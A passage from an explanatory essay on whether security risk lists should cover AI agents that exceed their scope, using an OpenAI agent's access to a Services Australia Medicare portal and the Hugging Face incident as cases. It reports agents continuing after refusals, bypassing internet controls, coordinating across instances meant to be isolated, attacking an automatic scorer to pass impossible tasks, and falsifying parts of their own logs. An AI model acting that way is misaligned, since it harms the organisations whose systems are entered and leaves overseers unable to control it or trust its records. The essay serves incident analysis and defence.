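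The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The public accounts agree that the agent was trying to finish its research task and continued after the portal refused its requests, which makes this a case of exceeded scope. OpenAI says it did not intend the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the breaches happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI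 Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government published the recommendations, but not the findings, of its rapid review in November.

The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the message the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

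### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face case were also under evaluation, and no business had deployed them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cyber security tasks with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. The agents also reached a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

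Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

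Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, so they had not simply misread their instructions. But they acted partly on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented that check.

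METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report mentions every important redaction it knows of. Despite these limits, METR had much better evidence of motive than Hugging Face could have got from its own logs.

The case also gives reason to doubt that an agent's logs are accurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. The invoice company should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't write to them. It also needs someone with the authority to act on an alert. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious agent activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

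Neither case shows how often agents in ordinary business use exceed their scope. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is OpenAI's own claim, but the test's reduced safeguards and impossible tasks do make it a poor guide to how an agent would behave in the invoice company's mailbox.

The OWASP entry that fits both cases best is rogue agents. Cross presents Hugging Face as an example of supply chain risk, which fits less well because the agents broke into systems instead of arriving inside a compromised component. For Hugging Face and Services Australia, each case was an intrusion, and neither could have applied the remedies for excessive agency because they didn't control the agents' permissions.

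### Should security lists stay with attacks?

MITRE and NIST in effect limit their lists to attacks, and there are good reasons for that choice. A check digit can be excellent protection against smudged scans but useless against an attacker, who can study the control and look for a way past it. Errors and attacks also need different tests. The company can estimate its agent's error rate by running 1,000 ordinary invoices through it, but that won't show what a determined fraudster could do. A list that tried to cover every way software can fail would also lose the focus that makes ten entries useful. On this view, wrong answers belong to reliability work, and agents that exceed their scope belong to AI safety research.

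The case for a wider scope starts with the harmed organisation, which has to respond in much the same way whether or not there was an attacker. Services Australia had to confirm the vulnerability, search its logs and take the portal offline, as it would have after a criminal's break-in. The invoice company likewise has to suspend the agent and stop unsent payments before it knows why an earlier one went wrong. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that people could use agents to do such things accidentally or intentionally, and urged organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That advice may be sound, but OpenAI has an interest in the argument because it shifts some attention from OpenAI's agents to other organisations' defences.

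OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) proposes working with governments on how to identify, disclose and respond to AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted the recommendation, but its acceptance created no duty to report and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

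Leaving these cases to safety work also assumes that safety work has an established way to report them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carries a statement from OpenAI that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including examples that don't look like traditional security incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so a strict division between safety and security would split that incident between the two fields.

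The cause of an incident still matters after the first response. An honest recipient may return a payment, and a developer can hand over its agent's transcripts. OpenAI, for example, offered to share evidence with Services Australia. The cause also matters in law. The Medicare access broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts.

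The wider scope is more convincing for containment, logs and recovery, and the narrower one for prevention and testing. The OWASP list can include both, because excessive agency already applies whatever the cause, and prompt injection can keep its own tests and defences. The invoice company could add a cause field to its incident record, set to "unknown" by default, and suspend the agent's credentials without waiting for anyone to fill it in.
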